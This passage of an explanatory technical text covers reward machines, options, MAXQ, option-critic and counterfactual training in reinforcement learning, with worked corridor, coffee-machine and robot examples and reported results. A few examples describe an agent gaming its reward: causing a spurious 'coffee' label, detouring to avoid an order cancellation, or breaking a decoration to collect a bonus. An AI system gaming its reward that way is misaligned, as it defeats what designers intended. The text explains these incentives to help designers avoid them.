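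Varricchione and colleagues also tested a continuous task in which the agent touched eight numbered balls and then had to respond, in reverse order, to whether each number was odd or even. The agent with the stack machine learned the task on both the smaller and the larger map. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember, improved on the smaller map but failed on the larger one.

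### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Counters and stacks let a reward depend on more kinds of history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies three classes of task that raise other difficulties. It requires a reward to rank all policies correctly. A reward can always make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, but training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

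Their theorems concern Markov rewards and don't settle whether a reward machine would do better. But an agent with a reward machine still maximises an expected sum. If a policy tosses a fair coin at the start and then follows either policy C or policy D, its expected return is the average of theirs, however many states the machine has.

In a multi-objective task, the agent has several reward functions and a rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the rule's ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards also does so. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express a rule that gives one objective absolute priority over another, maximises the lowest-scoring objective, or maximises one objective once another has reached a threshold.

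Suppose a courier makes two deliveries a day and the aim is to maximise the smaller of two offices' expected daily deliveries. Policy C always serves the first office and policy D always serves the second, so each scores 0. A policy that chooses between C and D by coin toss each morning gives each office one delivery a day on average and scores 1. No reward machine can rank it above both C and D, because its expected return is the average of theirs. But if the aim is for both offices to receive a delivery every day, a machine can record which offices the courier has served that day and give a reward only when both have had a delivery. Machine states help when the trade-off applies within each episode rather than to averages across episodes.

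More memory is often enough to express a risk-sensitive task. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher expected reward. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function, such as a square root, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ ≥ 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank every trajectory the same way, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A Markov reward therefore can't make the return a strictly concave function of the original return.

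A reward machine can do this if there are only finitely many possible totals. It records the total c so far and, when the original reward is r, gives a reward of √(c + r) − √c. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. An original reward of 5 then becomes about 2.24 for an agent that has nothing and about 0.53 for one that already has 20. With discounting, the machine must also keep track of time. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that every sequence of states and actions is possible, whereas in the product process the machine state has to match the history. Skalse and Abate acknowledge a similar exception for tree-shaped environments, where histories never rejoin after they split. A reward machine still cannot express a penalty on the variance of the return. If C always earns 0 and D always earns 2, neither has any variance, but the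 coin-tossing policy does, and its expected return under any reward machine is still the average of theirs.

A modal task depends on what the agent could have done, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate prove that in any known environment, some ordinary reward gives the same ranking of policies as the modal task. No single reward does this in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what the agent could have done.

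Machine states don't solve this problem. Suppose two buildings are identical except that in one of them a door locks behind the agent. If the agent walks through and never tries to go back, its steps are the same in both buildings, so the machine receives the same events and outputs the same rewards. The labelling function could output a "no way back" label, but someone would have to work out in advance where that label applies, and a Markov reward could then use the same information. A machine could also require the agent to show that it can go back by doing so, but that is a different and longer task.

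### Changing subgoals and a fixed objective

In the product process, the agent has the same objective throughout a staged task, which is to maximise the expected discounted reward over the whole episode. Only the subgoal changes between stages, and the agent's values for one stage include the reward it can get in later stages.

In the five-square corridor, an agent at square 1 with the machine in u₁ is four steps from delivery, so its expected return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the coffee had gone undetected and the machine had stayed in u₀, the agent would first have to step off the square and back on, and its expected return would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The transition to u₁ gives no reward itself, but it raises the agent's expected return by about 0.14. The agent therefore has a reason to cause the transition, including by any action that makes the labelling function output coffee when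 there is none.

The agent can also have reason to prevent a transition. Suppose the designer lets a dispatcher cancel the order when the agent, already carrying coffee, steps on the dispatcher's square. The machine then gives a reward of 0.2 and the episode ends. An agent next to that square can get 0.2 at once, or avoid the square and deliver. Delivery on the 16th step is worth 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, so the best policy will take a route of up to 16 steps to avoid the cancellation. The designer could remove this incentive by setting the cancellation reward equal to the return the agent would have expected from delivering, but that amount depends on where the agent is and how well it can perform the task. If the reward is too high, the agent has reason to seek out the dispatcher.

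Later stages give no such incentive to a policy trained only until the current stage ends. In option-based training, the agent learns one option for each transition of the machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave the value of the next state out of the update for the step that ends an option, so the coffee option's values don't depend on whether the dispatcher later cancels the order. The option still gets more reward by triggering its own transition. The higher policy, which chooses among options, does count later rewards, so the incentive remains there and can still affect which transitions the agent pursues.

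The designer wrote all of these subgoal changes into the machine. If the customer decides to have tea instead, and "tea" is not among the event symbols, the machine stays in u₁ and still gives a reward of 1 for coffee. The designer has to replace the machine. That replacement is not a transition in the old product process, so the agent's Q-values don't account for it. They are estimates for the old reward, and the agent needs more training, although an off-policy method can reuse recorded steps with the new machine's rewards. An episode already in progress may be harder to continue, because the old machine's state records only what the old task required. If the new task depends on whether the agent has already collected the mail, and the old machine didn't track mail, its state doesn't show whether this has happened.

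## Options and their subgoal rewards

Sutton and colleagues define an option formally as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I is the initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option.
- π is the option's policy, which selects actions while the option runs.
- β is the termination condition. On each arrival in a state s, the option stops with probability β(s).

A single action also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step.

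Their main example is a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise in one of the other three. Each room has two options, one for each hallway leading out of it. Suppose the agent picks the option for the right-hand hallway. The option's policy selects "right", but the agent slips and moves up. β is 0 on that square, so the option continues, and the policy selects the best direction from there. When the agent reaches the hallway, β is 1, so the option ends and the higher policy picks another. β is also 1 in the room's other hallway, so slipping into it ends the option without reaching the target. The policy covers every square in the room, so a slip usually adds only a few steps, whereas it could make a fixed list of moves fail.

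An option can also time out, but its stopping rule then depends on how long it has run as well as on the state. Klissarov and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't track elapsed time. The option stops with probability 1/H at every step, so it lasts H steps on average.

### Choosing among options

The higher policy needs a value for each option in each state. The best achievable values satisfy this equation:

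Q(s, o) = E[r + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′)]

Option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in s′. The term r is the discounted task reward the agent collects while the option runs, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ. The maximum is the value of the best option available in s′, and γᵏ discounts that value more the longer option o runs. The expectation E averages over everything random, including k and s′. If every option lasts one step, this is the ordinary equation behind Q-learning. With longer options, the agent faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions varies.

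The learning rule changes in the same way. When an option ends, the agent makes this update:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [r + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Suppose an agent with coffee is 12 steps from the office and picks an option that takes it there, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and all estimates at zero. The reward of 1 comes on the last step, so r = 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, and the first delivery raises the estimate at the starting square to 0.16. Ordinary Q-learning would have updated only the estimate for the final step and needed many more deliveries before any value reached the starting square.

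This rule makes just one update per completed option, which wastes most of the experience. Sutton and colleagues therefore also give a version that updates after every step, for every option whose policy would have selected the action the agent took. In the four rooms, an agent that moved at random, one step at a time, learned accurate values for hallway options it had never chosen. Sutton and colleagues prove that the values converge if the options' policies are deterministic and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

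### The same reward, a different set of policies

Options affect which sequences of steps the agent can produce and which it is likely to try first. As the corridor example showed, they don't add to the rewards a designer can express, since a sequence earns the same return whichever options produced it.

An agent that can choose only from a fixed set of options may be unable to follow the best policy. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, an agent with only the hallway options could reach it only by chance while walking between hallways. If the agent can also choose single-step actions, every ordinary policy remains possible, so the best policy over options is as good as the best policy overall.

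That guarantee concerns the best policy, not how fast the agent finds it. In the rooms, agents with hallway options as well as single actions reached the goal much sooner than agents with only single actions, even in the first episode, though the advantage was smaller when the goal was in the middle of a room. But Sutton and colleagues cite a finding that extra options may slow planning when the initial value estimates are too high, and Klissarov and colleagues cite a case in which badly matched options made exploration much worse.

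An agent can recover some of the loss from a restricted set of options without planning over single actions. In another of Sutton and colleagues' examples, each option moved the agent straight to one of seven landmarks, and the best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. They then let the agent drop an option partway whenever continuing it had a lower value than choosing again. The agent cut the corners of the route and finished in 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route. They prove that interrupting options by this rule never makes a policy worse.

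### Options with a reward of their own

In these examples, the designer supplied each option's policy, and the task reward was the only reward. An agent can also learn an option's policy from a pseudo-reward, but the guarantees differ. With ready-made options, Q-learning finds the best policy that those options allow. With learned options, the agent maximises the pseudo-reward within an option and the task reward when it chooses among options. A policy that is best for the pseudo-reward may be poor for the task.

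Sutton and colleagues define such a pseudo-reward by assigning a subgoal value g(s) to each state s where the option can end. The agent learns the policy that maximises the task reward collected on the way plus the subgoal value of the state where the option ends, both discounted. For each hallway option, they set g to 1 in the target hallway and 0 in the other hallway and everywhere else outside the room. An agent moving at random learned all eight options at once.

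### MAXQ

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich builds a whole hierarchy from subtasks of this kind. The designer gives each subtask a set of terminal states, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it can use, and a pseudo-reward for ending in each terminal state. The agent then learns a policy for each subtask.

Dietterich's example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. It has to collect a passenger from one of four marked squares and take them to a marked square, which may be the same one. Each action gives a reward of −1, a successful delivery gives 20, and an illegal pickup or drop-off gives a further −10. The root task uses two subtasks, Get and Put. Both use a third, Navigate, which drives the taxi to a given square.

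MAXQ splits the value of a choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while it carries out a, which may be a single action or a subtask. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the discounted reward it expects from the end of a until the parent task i ends. Suppose the passenger is three squares away and the destination is five squares beyond that, and ignore discounting. Get receives −3 for driving and −1 for the pickup, so its V is −4. Put then receives −6 for its actions and +20 for the delivery, so the root's completion value is 14, and the total value of choosing Get is −4 + 14 = 10. Get's value splits the same way, into −3 for Navigate and −1 for completing Get afterwards.

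This split lets each subtask ignore whatever doesn't affect it. Navigate needs only the taxi's square and the target, which gives 100 combinations, while the whole problem has 500 states. Get and Put can also share what the agent learns about driving. Dietterich found that MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when subtasks ignored irrelevant details. When they didn't, MAXQ did no better than an earlier hierarchical method, and sometimes worse.

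The pseudo-reward influences only the subtask's own policy. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains that the algorithm keeps two value functions for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward and guides the agent within the subtask. The parent uses the other, V, which excludes the pseudo-reward, so a bonus for fetching something does not count as progress on the task.

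The learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best for the whole task among all the policies the hierarchy allows. It can outperform a recursively optimal policy because the best result for the whole task may require a subtask to do worse by its own measure.

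### Two coffee machines

An office has two coffee machines. The agent uses one option to get coffee and another to carry it to the office. The first option gives a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching either machine, and delivering the coffee gives the task reward of 1. Each reward comes on the last step of its option, and γ is 0.9.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the machine | 3 | 5 |
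| Steps from the machine to the office | 12 | 4 |
| Return for the coffee option | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 |
| Return for the whole task | 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 |

The coffee option learns to go to A, so the agent delivers the coffee after 15 steps instead of the 9 it would take by going to B. The recursively optimal policy earns 0.23 and the hierarchically optimal one 0.43. More training doesn't change this, because each option is already optimal for its own reward. If the higher policy has only these two options, it can't send the agent to B instead, since its only option for getting coffee leads to A.

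A pseudo-reward that depends on where the option ends can fix this. If the pseudo-reward at each machine is the discounted value of continuing from there, it is 0.9 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.28 at A and 0.9 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.66 at B. The option's return is then 0.9² × 0.9¹² = 0.9¹⁴ for A and 0.9⁴ × 0.9⁴ = 0.9⁸ for B, the same as the returns for the whole task. Approximate pseudo-rewards would also work, as long as the one at B is at least 1.24 times the one at A.

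But the designer has to know or guess how useful each ending is. Dietterich acknowledges that this can be difficult, though he cites a method by Dean and Lin that revises such guesses automatically. The repair also makes the option harder to reuse. If the office moves so that it is 4 steps from A and 12 from B, the same pseudo-reward sends the agent to the wrong machine. To avoid that, the coffee option would have to depend on the office's location, but subtasks were quick to learn because they ignored such details.

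Another solution is to train a separate option for each machine. Dietterich notes that the problem doesn't arise when a subtask has only one terminal state. The higher policy then compares 0.23 with 0.43 and picks B, but this adds an option for every machine in the building. The designer could also let the higher policy use single actions, so that the agent can walk to B one step at a time. The agent would have to find that route without using the coffee option, which would still be available as a quick way to A.

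### Discovering options

Dietterich leaves the choice of subgoals to the designer, as do Sutton and colleagues. Klissarov and colleagues survey methods that find subgoals automatically, and many of these look for bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms. One way to find a bottleneck is to count how many shortest paths pass through each state. If a single doorway joins two rooms of 20 squares each, it lies on the shortest paths between all 400 pairs of squares in different rooms. The agent then learns an option with a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching the doorway.

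A doorway remains useful when the goal moves, so such options suit families of related tasks. They help less with a first task, because some of these methods must solve it several times before they can identify a bottleneck. Most of the methods also need an explicit map of the states, which is impractical in large or continuous environments. Klissarov and colleagues add that, with a few exceptions, researchers don't understand well how targeting bottlenecks helps increase task reward.

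Other methods derive options from a learned representation of the environment. They begin with the graph Laplacian, a matrix that encodes which states are connected, and compute its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector e assigns a number to every state, and the corresponding option has this pseudo-reward:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

In a corridor, the numbers in one of these eigenvectors rise steadily from one end to the other, so an agent following its option walks to the far end. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the difference between the eigenvector's values at the path's end and start. An agent that steps away from a square and back therefore gains nothing, whereas the agent in the first corridor example could collect 0.5 each time it returned to the coffee square.

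Neural networks can approximate the eigenvectors when there are too many states to list. Klissarov and colleagues report that options from such approximations have been effective in Atari games, 3D navigation and continuous control, for which they cite two papers from 2026. They also cite Theophilou and Şimşek (2025), who combined the representation with counts of the agent's visits to each state. The resulting options explored better, but they were tested only in environments small enough for a table of values. Most of this evidence concerns exploration, and an option that reaches distant states quickly is useful only if the task requires going there.

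Some methods instead reward an option for being recognisable. A second network predicts from the current state which option is running, and the option's reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where q is the probability the network assigns to the correct option z and p is how often the agent selects it. With six equally frequent options, a correct prediction made with certainty gives a reward of log 6, or about 1.79, and a prediction no better than chance gives 0. Klissarov and colleagues note that the resulting options tend to stay within a small area. Six options can be easy to tell apart even if none of them takes the agent far, so the agent can earn this reward without learning much that a later task could use.

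### Option-critic and the cost of switching

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) does without pseudo-rewards and trains the options directly on the task reward. It represents each option's policy and termination condition as adjustable functions, such as neural networks, and changes both by small steps that increase the expected return. The policy update makes an action more likely in proportion to its value while the option is running. The termination update moves β(s′, o) in the direction of

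−[Q(s′, o) − V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the average value of the options that the higher policy might choose in s′. If the current option is better than that average, it becomes less likely to stop there, and if it is worse, it becomes more likely to stop. This is a gradual version of the rule for interrupting options. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies option-critic to neural networks that use only some of their parts for each input.

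Klissarov and colleagues report that, in experiments on the four rooms, agents with options learned this way adapted better than non-hierarchical agents when the goal moved. But the options often degenerate. They may shrink to a single step each, or one option may run throughout every episode, leaving the agent without a useful hierarchy.

Nothing in the task reward prevents this. As *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out, single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, so options trained only for return tend to disappear. The termination update can also cause this. If the higher policy always picks the most valuable option, V(s′) is the highest of the options' values, so the bracket is 0 for the best option and negative for the rest. The updates can then make an option more likely to stop, but never less likely. The other outcome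 is possible because one option's policy can be optimal for the whole task, which leaves nothing for the others to do.

The usual remedy is a penalty for switching, which *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) calls a deliberation cost. It adds a constant η to the bracket, so the update makes stopping more likely only when the average exceeds the current option's value by more than η. If the current option is worth 0.40 and the average is 0.43, the bracket without the penalty is −0.03 and the option becomes more likely to stop. With η = 0.05, the bracket is +0.02 and the option becomes less likely to stop.

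The cost counters the drift towards options that last a single step, but it doesn't prevent one option from taking over. A high enough η makes that more likely, because switching is then never worthwhile. The designer no longer has to specify subgoals, but still has to choose η for each environment and so decide how long the agent should stay with one option. Klissarov and colleagues regard a more general solution as an open problem.

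## Training a policy on a known reward machine

When a designer supplies a reward machine, the agent starts training with the stages, the transitions between them and their rewards. It doesn't have to discover any subgoals and only has to learn how to act. Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three ways of learning this, which differ in how much they use the machine.

The five-square corridor shows how they work. The coffee is at square 1, the office is at square 5, and the agent starts at square 3. Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, and all estimates start at zero.

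### Q-learning on the product process

The simplest method is plain Q-learning on the product process. When action a takes the agent from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with reward r, the agent makes this update:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a)]

If the step ends the episode, there is no next action, so the agent leaves out the maximum.

An agent that walks from square 3 to the office without coffee gets no reward, and all its estimates stay at zero until its first delivery. That delivery raises only the estimate for the last step, Q(4, u₁, right), to 0.5. If the agent takes the direct route every time, the estimate for the first step becomes positive only on the sixth delivery.

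### Counterfactual updates

The agent can get more out of the same walk. It has seen that going right from square 4 leads to the office, and the machine specifies what that step would have earned with coffee. Counterfactual updates (CRM) use each observed step to update the estimates for every machine state v in U:

Q(s, v, a) ← Q(s, v, a) + α [r̄ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, v′, a′) − Q(s, v, a)]

Here r̄ = δᵣ(v)(s, a, s′) is the reward the machine would have given in v, and v′ = δᵤ(v, L(s, a, s′)) is the state it would have moved to. The step from square 4 to square 5 without coffee produces two updates:

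| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | New value of Q(4, v, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (actual) | 0 | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (counterfactual) | 1 | end | 0.5 |

If the agent turns back and walks from 3 to 5 again, still without coffee, Q(3, u₁, right) rises to 0.225 and Q(4, u₁, right) to 0.75. When the agent first carries coffee to square 3, its value estimates are already highest for going straight to the office.

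The extra updates are valid because the next square depends only on the current square and the action, not on the machine state, so an observed step is a fair sample for every stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the usual convergence proof for Q-learning therefore applies directly. With a table of values, CRM converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as plain Q-learning on the product process.

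Counterfactual updates can be wrong if the environment behaves differently at different stages. Suppose a robot slips more often when it carries coffee, but its state doesn't record whether it has any. Steps it took without coffee would then give it the wrong probabilities for steps with coffee. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) studies tasks in which the transition probabilities depend on the automaton's state. It limits counterfactual updates to automaton states that share the same probabilities. The agent has to infer which states do, and a wrong inference leads to updates from the wrong distribution, so the main algorithm omits counterfactual updates by default.

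CRM revises Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. If the agent is learning several tasks, the updates cover all their machines. In one office example, three tasks have 13 machine states between them, so each step updates 13 Q-functions, and an agent that passes the office while patrolling also learns something about deliveries.

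With tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM needs a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. To implement CRM, the programmer only has to add the counterfactual steps to the replay buffer, the store of past steps that the network learns from. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well with neural networks, but CRM needed a larger network, with three layers of 1,024 units compared with six layers of 64 in each of QRM's networks.

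### One option per transition

Option-based training divides the task by learning one option for each pair of machine states ⟨u, w⟩ that an arrow connects. The option can start whenever the machine is in u, and it ends when the machine leaves u or the episode ends. For the coffee task, the useful options are ⟨u₀, u₁⟩, which fetches coffee, and ⟨u₁, end⟩, which delivers it. A designer who knows that the other options, for staying in the same machine state and for breaking a decoration, are useless can remove them, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did in their experiments.

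Each option learns from the machine's reward plus a pseudo-reward:

- If the machine moves from u to w, the option gets a bonus r⁺.
- If the machine moves from u to any other state, the option gets a penalty r⁻.
- If the machine stays in u, the option gets nothing extra.

Each observed step updates all the options, using the same counterfactual reasoning as CRM. With r⁺ = 1, the agent's first step onto the coffee square raises the coffee option's estimate for that step to 0.5. Under CRM, the estimate for the same step in u₀ stays at zero until the value of a delivery has propagated back to it.

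The bonus depends on how the designer draws the machine. The reward machine described earlier for the coffee task had one terminal state for both deliveries and broken decorations. With r⁺ = 1, the option ⟨u₁, end⟩ would get 2 for a delivery and 1 for a breakage. An agent one step from a decoration and eight steps from the office would prefer to break the decoration, because its discounted return would be 1 for the breakage and 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, for the delivery. To prevent this, the designer has to give breakages a separate terminal state.

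A higher policy chooses among the options that start in the current machine state. It learns by the update rule for options given earlier, with pairs ⟨s, u⟩ as the states and only the task's own reward, excluding the bonuses and penalties. When the task is to bring both coffee and mail, the higher policy can learn to fetch whichever is closer first.

Option-based training may not find an optimal policy, even with tabular learning and unlimited experience. In the example of the two coffee machines, the coffee option takes the agent to the nearest machine without accounting for the rest of the trip. CRM avoids this because its update for reaching the coffee includes the value of the next stage, Q(s′, u₁, a′), which is higher at a machine closer to the office.

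### The grids and the coloured balls

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the three methods in four simulated environments with faultless event detection. In the office grid, the agent alternated among four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling squares A to D, all without breaking a decoration. They ran 60 trials and scored each agent by its average reward per step, normalized so that an optimal policy scores 1. This score is easier to interpret than a discounted return. If a policy takes 104 steps where the best takes 100, it scores 0.96 by this measure but 0.66 by normalized discounted return with γ = 0.9.

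CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and did far better than plain Q-learning. The option-based agent learned faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. In another 60 trials that used only the task of delivering both coffee and mail, CRM still did better, but by a smaller margin, because the agent had no other tasks to learn about at the same time.

The differences were much larger in the Minecraft-like grid, where the agent had ten object-making tasks on ten random maps, with six trials per map. Rewards are rarer in this grid because the agent has to gather materials and use tools before it gets one, and Toro Icarte and colleagues describe plain Q-learning as hopeless there.

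In the box of moving coloured balls, positions and speeds vary continuously, so the agents used Double DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. CRM found the best policies, both on all ten tasks together and on the single task of touching red, green and blue in strict order. On all ten tasks, the option-based agent again learned faster at first but ended with worse policies than CRM. This result is weaker evidence than the one from the office grid, because there were only two trials on each of ten maps and the convergence proofs for tabular methods don't apply to neural networks.

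### Two tasks for a running robot

The HalfCheetah robot has continuous actions as well. Here, all three methods used DDPG, which trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose forces with a high Q-value. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each of two tasks 20 times, having chosen the tasks to show the strengths and weaknesses of CRM and option-based training.

The first task was the back-and-forth run between points A and B described earlier, with a limit of 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the CRM agent completed about 9 laps and the option-based agent about 6. The CRM agent completed more because it slowed down before each point so that it could turn back quickly. Each option was trained only to reach its point, so the option-based agent arrived at full speed and ran on for several steps before it could turn.

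Plain DDPG on the product process did no better than a random policy, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing. It gets a lap reward only by completing a whole lap. If the machine gives the reward for returning to A, CRM can learn from any arrival at A, even by a robot that has never been to B.

In the second task, the robot had to run past points B, C, D and E to reach F. The reward machine was a chain of six states, and apart from the penalty for force, its only reward was 1,000 for reaching F. Option-based training did best, getting the robot to F in under 90 steps. With CRM, the robot got there in 120 steps in some runs, but the results were unreliable.

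CRM helps little here because the robot passes the other four points on its way to F. By the time it arrives, the machine is already in the last state of the chain, so the counterfactual updates add no reward that the robot would otherwise have missed. The options, however, receive a bonus at every point. Training each one to reach its point as fast as possible also does little harm in this task, since a robot that runs past B at full speed is well placed to reach C.

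The choice between CRM and options therefore depends mainly on two features of the task. CRM helps when the agent often comes across events that would be useful at another stage. Options do well when finishing each stage quickly also helps with the next. If the agent rarely reaches any event, it has little to learn from with either method.

### Computing cost

CRM makes one update per machine state after each step, and option-based training makes one per option. Toro Icarte and colleagues report these average running times:

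| Environment | Plain baseline | CRM | Option-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Coloured balls, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
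| Coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, back and forth | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| HalfCheetah, chain | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

Computing time rises steeply with the number of tasks because every step updates the machine states or options of all of them. A graphics processor can carry out many of these updates in parallel, which helps explain the small differences on single tasks with neural networks. On a physical robot, where each step takes real time and wears out parts, extra computing is usually worthwhile if it reduces the number of steps needed. In a fast simulator, the plain baseline can take many more steps in the same time, although even 30 million steps were not enough on the back-and-forth task.

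### What the machine saves in theory

An agent's regret is the total reward it loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. Suppose training lasts T steps, in episodes of H steps each, and |S|, |A| and |U| are the numbers of environment states, actions and machine states. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024), an algorithm that treats the product process as an arbitrary decision process can't guarantee a regret below the order of √(H|U||S||A|T). The paper's algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, uses the known machine to achieve √(H|S||A|T) for large T, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can guarantee a lower order.

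The formula no longer includes the number of machine states. For a machine with 16 states, the regret bound is a quarter of the product-process bound. Since the average regret per step falls in proportion to 1/√T, the product-process bound takes 16 times as many steps to reach the same average.

UCBVI-PRM achieves this by keeping one set of counts, shared by all stages, of how often each action in each environment state led to each next state. From these counts it estimates the environment's transition probabilities, and it uses the machine to work out those of the product process. It then plans a policy, adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. If the agent has gone right from square 4 a hundred times without coffee, those tries still count once it has coffee. CRM also reuses experience across stages, but it updates Q-values directly instead of estimating probabilities.

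The guarantee applies only when T is at least H³|S|³|A|². That is 500,000 steps for an environment with five states, two actions and episodes of ten steps, and 16 trillion for a grid of 100 squares with four actions and episodes of 100 steps.

Lin and Zhang also tested UCBVI-PRM in experiments, averaging each result over 16 runs. In RiverSwim, a standard test in which the agent swims against a current, they compared it with two earlier algorithms that also use the machine. It had no clear advantage with 5 positions, but its advantage grew with 10 and 15. They also tested it in a small warehouse where an item had a 20% chance of not being ready and the delivery point had a 10% chance of being occupied. This task requires a probabilistic reward machine, in which an event leads to each possible next state with some probability. UCBVI-PRM had lower regret than a similar algorithm on the product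 process in grids of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 squares, with the widest margin in the largest grid.

The two earlier algorithms came from Bourel and colleagues, who extended that work in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024). They study tasks that never end, such as a patrol, and measure regret against the best long-run average reward. Their algorithm doesn't need to know the machine's transitions in advance, only to observe its current state. Much of the improvement therefore comes from knowing that the environment behaves the same way at every stage, rather than from knowing the machine's transitions.

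Regret in this setting depends on the diameter D of the product process, which is the largest expected number of steps between any two states under the fastest policy for that pair. D can grow with the number of stages, because an agent may have to complete many of them to get from one state to another. For machines without random transitions, Bourel and colleagues prove a bound whose main term replaces D with a smaller quantity that accounts for only the machine states that can come next. In one of their examples, where the machine states form a ring, D grows in proportion to the size of the ring, but the smaller quantity stays the same. Over long runs, their bounds are smaller by a factor of between √|U| and |U|^(3/2), depending on the task, than those of a standard algorithm that ignores the machine.

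They also prove that the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order √(D|S||A|T), even if the algorithm knows the machine and its rewards. An agent that knows the machine doesn't have to relearn the environment for each stage, but it still has to explore the environment once, because the machine doesn't specify where the coffee is.

Plain learning on a real product process may lose less than the lower bounds for arbitrary decision processes suggest. Those bounds come from specially constructed worst cases, and Bourel and colleagues point out that the worst cases behind the standard bound in their setting could never arise from combining an environment with a reward machine.

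### Later results on larger environments and many tasks

Later experiments applied counterfactual updates to machines that count or track time. On the letter task described earlier, Varricchione and colleagues found that an agent with a counting automaton succeeded with counterfactual updates but not with plain Q-learning. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines so that tasks can include deadlines and minimum delays. Each observed step also produces updates for other clock readings and waiting times. On tasks of driving a taxi and crossing a frozen lake, agents with these updates earned significantly higher returns and finished sooner than agents without them.

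*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combines CRM with hindsight experience replay for cases where the agent rarely reaches the event it needs. Hindsight replay changes the goal in a recorded attempt to something the agent did achieve. Suppose a warehouse robot has to pick up a box and take it to a certain position, but carries it somewhere else. CRM can use the robot's steps to learn about other stages of the same task. Hindsight replay also turns the failed attempt into a successful example by treating the place where the robot ended up as the destination.

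This requires a goal whose details the program can change. An ordinary label such as "delivered" hides the coordinates inside the labelling function, so Olivieri and colleagues write the conditions as formulas over positions and other quantities. In their continuous-control experiments, the combination appears to do better than CRM alone on tasks with complex goals.

The largest environments appear in work that returns to plain learning on the product process. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a language model, to write the machines for most of its tasks, along with code for the labelling functions and a short description of each machine state. A single policy receives the environment state and an embedding of the current machine state's description, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar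 embeddings, so what the agent learns about one can help with the other.

One task was to mine a diamond in a three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, where the agent first had to gather wood, stone and iron. With the reward machine, the agent consistently completed the whole sequence. The same learning algorithm made very little progress when rewarded only for the diamond. The reward machine also raised success rates on most of the robot-arm tasks tested, and with it the agent solved three long grid puzzles on which every baseline failed. These results are averages over only three runs.

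The machines in these experiments added rewards for subgoals such as collecting a key, so the comparison with the diamond reward alone doesn't isolate the effect of tracking the stage. Creus Castanver and colleagues separated the two effects by training one agent on up to ten grid tasks at once. With only the stage descriptions, the agent had too little reward to learn from, and its performance fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. With only the extra rewards, it could learn several tasks but struggled because it had no information about the current subgoal. With both, it still performed well on ten tasks.

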